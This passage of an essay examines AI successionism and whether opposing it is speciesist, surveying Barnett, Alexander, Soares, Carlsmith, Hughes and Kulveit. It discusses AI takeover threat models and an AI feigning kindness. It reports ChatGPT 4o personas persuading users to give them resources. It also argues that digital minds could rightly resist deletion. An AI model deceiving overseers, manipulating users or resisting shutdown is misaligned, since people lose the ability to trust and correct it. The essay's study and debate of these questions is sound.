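The other figures are informal. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten says that 5–10% of people in AI development would find it acceptable for AI to replace humanity, but cites no survey. *Why I am not a successionist* puts the share at "a large fraction" of the AI safety community, based on the writer's impression. Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that approximately 8.3 billion of the 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want superintelligent AI to take over, which is rhetorical but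 probably right about most people.

A survey would also have to separate approval from resignation. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a big AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. The employee called this "not my preferred outcome" but said he feared extinction more. He didn't welcome the end of human control, but he would probably have told a pollster that he accepted it.

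The label "AI successionism" is also uncertain. Torres complains in another 2026 article that it leaves out the many technologists who reject replacement by AI but hope to upload their minds and become a new species themselves.

Musk's position is now unclear. On 5 October 2026 he posted that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" would be a great success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads its operating system. Torres quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk may have meant only that spreading intelligence would be an achievement for humanity. But the metaphor is a strange choice for someone who had told Page he was pro-human, because a bootloader is no longer needed once the operating system is running.

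### Matthew Barnett on delaying AI

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made the most careful version of the charge, using the word "speciesist", in a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. He criticises one argument for delaying AI, which he thinks is common among effective altruists. He doesn't predict or recommend that AI replace humanity, and he says that everyone's death would be a moral disaster.

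That argument starts from Bostrom's idea of astronomical waste. The future could contain so many good lives, across so much of space, that even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing them all is worth more than reaching that future sooner. AI might cause such a loss, and delaying it would give researchers time to make it safer. Delay is therefore justified, even if people alive now wait longer for better medicine and some die waiting.

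Barnett replies that this argument works for an asteroid but may not for AI. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to enjoy the future, whereas AIs that destroyed humanity might go on to build a civilisation across the galaxy. Utilitarians should count those AIs' well-being like anyone else's, so to treat the two disasters alike, they would have to show that the AIs' future would be worth much less than ours. Barnett says they rarely try, and concludes that they are relying on an "implicit speciesist preference" for humans. He adds that every generation of humans dies anyway and is replaced by new people.

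He makes exceptions for utilitarian arguments that AIs won't be conscious, that misaligned AIs will cause immense suffering, or that humans are more likely than AIs to promote well-being. He considers these arguments legitimate but says that effective altruists seldom make them in any detail. He says many of them lean the other way on consciousness, because they think it depends on what a system computes and not on what it is made of.

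Barnett infers a bias from the lack of any other stated reason, which is risky because people may leave out premises they think everybody knows. A commenter made this point, telling Barnett that he had heard the missing arguments "hundreds of times". The commenter wrote that humans care about many things and AIs will probably not care about the same ones, so a universe under their control would be worse by human standards.

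Barnett asked whose standards these were. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see whether the argument still sounded fair. The commenter answered that each human generation shares most of its values with the next, through genes and culture, and also has obligations to it. Barnett replied that AIs will learn from human data, so they won't be random minds either.

Barnett's North American test is clever, but it doesn't show that preferring certain values is speciesist. North Americans who feared that a conquering power would abolish everything they cared about wouldn't be bigots. Such a preference would also count just as much against humans with horrible values, so it isn't a preference for a species. Barnett can fairly say that it isn't impartial utilitarianism.

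Another commenter said that the burden of proof was on Barnett, since he had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. Barnett answered that the uncertainty was symmetrical. He thought it sensible to suspend judgment, because the AIs' future might be much worse than ours or much better.

But of the two mistakes, waiting too long is easier to correct than handing over too early. Humanity can still hand over the future once it knows whether AIs are conscious and what they want, but it probably can't take the future back afterward. Even utilitarians with no attachment to humans would therefore have a reason to wait, and if the astronomical waste argument is right, they would lose very little by waiting.

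The same commenter asked why Barnett drew the line at sentience and preferences, which seemed only slightly less arbitrary than species, and whether a thermostat has preferences. Barnett admitted that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral standpoint, but said he was addressing people who accept it. He also noted that those who fear an AI takeover already assume AIs will have goals. This is a fair point, but it leaves open whether goals without feelings would matter morally.

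If the distant future doesn't decide the matter, the decision depends on the effect on people alive today, and Barnett thinks delay would be bad for them. He supposed that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people would die each year during the pause. If AI could have saved them all, some 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die because of a pause that lowered the chance of losing everyone from 2% to 1%.

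On those figures, the pause would cause about eight times as many deaths as it prevented. This result assumes that AI medicine would prevent nearly every death. If it prevented fewer than about one in eight, the pause would prevent more deaths than it caused. The result also depends on the 2%, which Barnett took from an old post by the commenter. The commenter replied that this had been a deliberately low estimate, and expected a pause to cut the risk by more than one percentage point a year. The commenter conceded that below roughly that rate, pausing would be wrong for anyone who gave no weight to future lives. By this stage they were disagreeing about medicine and probabilities, and neither position depends on favouring humans.

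The commenter also said outright that they valued human civilisation more than an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Barnett doubted that most people care so much about the species. He imagined a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets a hundred years of utopia, then dies painlessly and is replaced by sentient aliens. In the second, everyone gets two hellish years, then dies painfully and is replaced by new humans. He expects most people to choose the first, and they surely would, but it also gives them a much better life that lasts ninety-eight years longer. To find out whether they care about the species, he would have to give them the same life in both cases and change only who comes afterwards.

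## How AI-safety writers answer the charge

Barnett accused people who want to delay AI of relying on an unstated preference for humans. Several AI-safety writers deny having such a preference. They would gladly see artificial minds flourish across the galaxy, but they don't expect AI companies, on their current course, to build minds worth giving way to. Other opponents of succession admit that they prefer humans and see nothing wrong with it. Some people think comparing the worth of humans and machines is beside the point, because nobody has to prove their worth before defending their life.

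### Whether the successor would be worth having

The blogger Scott Alexander once thought the gap in values between Page and Musk could not be bridged. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he says he changed his mind because he could imagine one future in which he would side with Page and another in which he would side with Musk. In the first, AIs are like humans but cleverer. They live peacefully beside people for a while, then settle the galaxy, where they make art, discuss philosophy and squabble over politics. In the second, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, leaving nothing conscious. Alexander expects something in between, which he might call "catastrophic" or "basically fine" depending on the details.

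Consciousness seems to matter most to him, since losing it forever might mean losing everything. Unlike Verdon and Bayeslord, he doesn't assume that the AIs that win out will be conscious, because consciousness may come with only a few of the many useful ways to process information. He would also like the successors to be distinct individuals, and he isn't sure whether many copies of one model would work together like a nation or like a hive mind. He hopes, too, that they will be curious and make art. Even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would study physics, because physics is useful. But music may be a by-product of how human brains work, and training an AI ruthlessly for one goal could remove anything like it.

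Consciousness is the most important of these conditions, because without it the future could not be good for anyone. A single enormous mind that enjoyed its existence would still be worth something, and so would a contented species with no music.

Page reportedly expected humans to merge with machines, which would make the choice between them less stark. Alexander doubts that this will happen by default. He points out that people have never merged with their guns or laptops, and that surgeons could implant a sword in someone's arm but nobody thinks it a good idea. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster and a program together could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any similar period in which human-AI hybrids have an advantage to end before anyone can build them.

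Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He published an earlier essay, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), partly so that people would stop taking him for a carbon chauvinist. In it he says he would count it as a win if "weird artificial and/or alien minds" filled the future and had fun in ways he could hardly understand. He thinks that caring about all minds is itself a human value, and that AIs won't acquire it merely by becoming intelligent.

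In one of his parables, humans meet the drones of an alien ant queen, who would like to kill them for their resources. The humans ask whether sentient beings naturally respect one another. "No", the drones reply, "that's a you thing". In another, an AI with no feelings burns the Earth and other civilisations for fuel and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that no one watches.

If this is what Soares fears, the charge of speciesism does not apply to him. But he acknowledges that he is stating his position rather than arguing for it, so the strength of his reply depends on how good his forecast is.

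In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano complained that Soares had not engaged with what Hanson and Sutton think. Christiano is not a successionist, and he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. But he summarised their case well. On his account, they argue that humans and AIs will probably want different things, and that humans would naturally prefer to get their way. That doesn't justify doing whatever it takes to get it, or keeping AIs as slaves forever, which humans wouldn't want if the positions were reversed. Our ancestors also put up with changes in values that they might have wished to prevent, and we have benefited. The galaxy full of paperclips is a misleading example, because AIs are unlikely to produce anything so sterile.

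Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* gives successionists another argument. An AI might turn out better than its makers, because evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can choose what to reward in an AI and can watch it more closely. But the article adds that an AI that has seized power is not a typical one, because the seizure suggests that its training failed. The argument is therefore stronger for an AI that people have chosen to trust than for one that has taken over.

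Christiano also thought AIs might well care enough about humans to spare them. He said that people care slightly about what cows want, and that an AI that cared about humans even a trillionth as much as about everything else might leave them alone. Soares objected that if five dollars could satisfy the preferences of every fish, he would rather spend it in a way that led them to learn the meaning of friendship, and an AI might likewise decide to improve humanity. Christiano answered that most people would try something else if a creature hated their help. He is probably right about people, but even an AI that left humans alone in one corner of the universe could fill the rest with puppet shows.

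Anyone who makes this kind of reply must be willing to drop it if AIs turn out to be conscious, curious and kind. Alexander and Soares would then have little to object to in the AIs' character. A successionist who expects such AIs can fairly say that the disagreement is about evidence.

### Preferring one's own kind

When Musk told Page that he was pro-human, he was expressing loyalty to humanity, not predicting what AIs would be like. People who defend that answer often compare humanity to a family. A mother wouldn't exchange her son for another boy, even if she admitted that the other boy was cleverer and kinder. Just as she doesn't expect the neighbours to love her son best, someone who loves humanity in this way needn't expect aliens to share that love. Bernard Williams defended loyalty to the species on similar grounds.

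But racists also say they prefer their own kind. Calling the preference natural doesn't help, because the urge to hurt one's rivals is natural too, and most people try to control it.

A more useful question is what the preference is supposed to justify. The mother may pay for her son's schooling and not for the neighbours' boy's, but she may not poison that boy so that her son gets a scholarship. Racists have usually done something closer to the poisoning, by enslaving, robbing or excluding people who already existed. Deciding not to build digital minds does not deprive them of anything, because they do not exist yet.

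James Hughes is a transhumanist, someone who wants people to use technology to exceed their present limits. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), he defends the gradual, democratic enhancement of human beings against objections from the bioethicist Nick Agar. But he thinks Agar's arguments work well against machine minds, including the argument that people have no obligation to create beings who will replace or govern them. Hughes wants "a strict immigration policy for machine minds".

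Suppose a man wants a strict immigration policy so that his great-grandchildren's neighbours will all be white. Most people would call him a racist, even if he never harms anyone and even though the neighbours he objects to don't exist yet. A successionist can ask why it is any better to want one's great-grandchildren's neighbours to be human.

The man's policy hurts the immigrants it keeps out, who already exist, while AIs that haven't been built have no lives to make worse. One could also say that a person's race is almost no guide to what they care about, whereas a machine might care about none of the things people care about. But someone who says this is no longer defending a preference for humans as such, and would have to welcome a machine that cared about the same things as people.

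The preference seems innocent as long as it only leads people to have children and not to build their own replacements. It would not entitle people to mistreat digital minds once they exist, just as loving a son does not entitle a parent to mistreat other people's children.

### The right to defend oneself

Even if AIs were provably conscious individuals who cared about art, Alexander would feel some resistance to letting them replace humanity. He imagines scientists detecting a huge alien fleet and learning from its messages that the aliens mean to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably have hopes and dreams. Alexander asks whether people should use some trick with microbes or computer viruses if it could defeat them, and he bets that even Page would side with humanity.

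Alexander then asks whether it is racist not to want English colonists to wipe out Native Americans, and whether a Native American who felt that way would be racist. He thinks that would be a very strange use of the word. In his view, the basic rights of life, liberty and property override such concerns, and aliens who would kill humanity are "not as superior to us as they think".

This is a good answer to anyone who would let AIs conquer humanity. A householder can object to a burglar taking his television without having to show that he would make better use of it. He could make the same objection to a human or a robot, so the argument passes the test that Anna passed.

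But if people can defend themselves without first proving their value, so can anyone else. Digital minds, if they come to exist, could make the same argument to people who want to delete them. They would have a point, and people who rely on rights to protect humanity should admit it. AI companies could also say that building superintelligence is their own project and that they needn't justify it to others, but they would be wrong, because the right to pursue a project doesn't include the right to endanger other people.

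Rights also don't protect people from losing in fair competition. A shopkeeper's right not to be robbed doesn't entitle him to keep his customers, and AIs might come to run the economy without violating anyone's rights.

### Carlsmith on treating AIs as outsiders

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks misaligned AI is a serious danger, but he takes the charge of prejudice more seriously than most people who share that fear. His ten-essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) is about how agents with different values should treat one another. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.) In one essay, *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, he examines Robin Hanson's accusation that people who fear AI are "othering" it, or treating it as an alien out-group. Hanson has written that "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong as words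 for this attitude.

As Carlsmith reconstructs the accusation, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder and steal, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims, so he attributes the extra fear to prejudice. He expects AIs to resemble us because companies will design them to do human jobs, and he expects the law to restrain them as it restrains people.

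Carlsmith finds this under-argued, because an AI can do a human job without having human values, and laws may not hold back AIs that have most of the hard power. He adds that AI-safety writers such as Yudkowsky do care about the happiness of digital minds. He also argues that some differences are worth fearing, and that it isn't bigotry to keep Bob away from your children if Bob, unlike you, enjoys murder.

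A commenter on the essay defended another part of Hanson's view, arguing that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else but don't, because they don't think of themselves as a group, and that the same may be true of AIs. This is a fair criticism of stories in which every AI joins the same plot, though humans could still be harmed in a fight between rival groups of AIs.

Carlsmith is more troubled by Hanson's point about future humans. Human values have changed a great deal, and Hanson thinks reasoning had little to do with it. If those values keep drifting, our descendants may have values as alien to us as an AI's. Anyone who wants to control AI for fear of alien values would then have a reason to control future people too.

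Hanson says we should be glad that the ancient Greeks didn't impose their values on us. Carlsmith points out that creatures devoted to causing suffering would be just as glad that nobody had prevented them. He would rather ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after thinking it over. Aristotle, who defended slavery, might see that he was wrong. If he would still be horrified by us, it is hard to see why he should have welcomed our arrival.

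Carlsmith does find speciesism in Yudkowsky's well-known proposal that a superintelligence should do what all living humans would want if they were wiser and better informed. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, he argues that if AIs with moral status already exist by then, they should plausibly have a say too. Excluding them "because they're not humans" would be speciesist, and excluding them because their values differ from ours would be a reason to exclude many humans as well. Yudkowsky's main advice is not to create such AIs until people are much readier for them. Carlsmith agrees but worries that people will need a better plan.

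Carlsmith doesn't think respect for AIs makes them safe. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, he recalls Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to put an electric fence round his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith still thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures.

### Would an AI without speciesism be safer?

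Some animal advocates worry instead that AI will learn speciesism from humans. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026) compares people's fear of a more powerful intelligence with the way people treat animals they consider less intelligent. Many people justify eating animals by saying that animals aren't very intelligent. An AI that learned this reasoning from human writing, and then became much more intelligent than humans, might apply it to them. Advocates who accept this argument want developers to train AIs to respect all sentient beings, however intelligent they are.

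The lesson would endanger humans if the AI concluded that beings less clever than itself matter less, but not if it concluded that beings less clever than humans matter less. The danger Soares describes doesn't require any such prejudice. His ant queen wants humans' resources and never claims that humans are inferior, much as people who clear a forest want the land and have nothing against the squirrels.

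An AI with no bias could also be dangerous. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power would have a reason to kill everyone and use their atoms for "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. A utilitarian AI could do this even if it counted each human's pleasure as much as anyone else's. To be safe, it would also have to care about what existing people want, including their wish not to be killed. Training AIs to take animals seriously is worth doing for the animals' sake, but from a purely selfish point of view, humans might be safer with an AI biased in their favour.

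### Why people become successionists

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI-safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. Most people who build advanced AI have heard that it might kill everyone, but they also want to think of themselves as good. People also find it sad to think of becoming obsolete and dreadful to think of extinction, and they like to be on the winning side. He argues that successionism relieves all this discomfort at once by letting the builders see themselves as heroes and the end of humanity as a good outcome.

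Kulveit thinks people put successionism together from ideas they already have, such as disgust at human cruelty, the notion that AIs are our children, and the rule "don't be speciesist". That rule appeals to people who grew up admiring the heroes of the civil rights movement, and it makes defending humanity look like bigotry.

Kulveit's account of successionists' motives is plausible, though he supports it with quotations rather than a study of successionists. Even if he is right about their motives, they could be right about AI, just as someone who dislikes robots could be right that robots are dangerous. He recognizes this and says he is setting aside whether successionism is true. He puts his arguments against it in an appendix.

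One commenter thought it bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and said someone could write a similar essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the belief that AI will bring doom, and already had notes on it. That essay would not be hard to write, since people who warn of the end of the world can also see themselves as heroes. Kulveit's advice to be suspicious of any view that casts you as a hero is good for both sides.

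The appendix has better arguments against handing over the future soon. One is that humanity is far less wise than it could be, so it should become wiser before making such a final decision. Another is that an AI persuading people it deserves to take over is not a good sign. Kulveit notes that some ChatGPT 4o personas have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, although few people would want that chatbot to run the future.

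### A kind successor

Suppose the AIs are conscious and kind, and never use force or deceit. They grow rich by being good at their work, and humans grow richer too. People enjoy the AIs' company so much that fewer and fewer people have children. After some centuries the last human dies of old age, and the AIs, who remember humanity fondly, settle the galaxy.

Faggella would presumably welcome this, and Alexander could probably accept it. His optimistic story allows for humans dying out, perhaps because they found sex robots more fun than real relationships, and he says he would be most willing to accept an AI replacing humans if it didn't want to do so by force. Soares would have to count the minds that filled the galaxy as a win, though he could still ask why humans had to disappear.

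Carlsmith discusses a less appealing version in which a sect of humans loves paperclips. They are law-abiding, kind and better than everyone else at business, and within a few decades they will hold most of the power. Nobody else will lose their home or freedom, but most of the universe will become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is more like losing a race to settle empty land than like suffering an invasion, and that it wouldn't justify the kind of violence people may use against invaders. The objection about waste wouldn't apply to kind AIs who filled the galaxy with happy lives.

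Hughes would object, because he agrees with Agar that people who depend on the goodwill of a power they can't understand are still living under its rule. The humans in this story would be in that position long before they died out. Kulveit allows that a wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over the future, but he denies that people alive now have any right to choose extinction for everyone who might come later. His objection applies more to Faggella, who wants to pick a successor, than to a decline that nobody planned.

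People who love humanity as they love their families couldn't accept the ending either. Some might accept slow change, if each generation approved of the next and thought of it as its own children. Otherwise they would grieve, but they couldn't say the AIs had wronged anyone. They could only have children themselves and try to persuade others to do the same.

In practice, nobody could just assume that the AIs were kind, because an AI pretending to be kind could behave just as well for as long as it needed to. Alexander says that making a successor to be proud of takes the same kind of work as learning to trust it with humanity's fate. He wants people to do that work instead of assuming they will get an AI they like.
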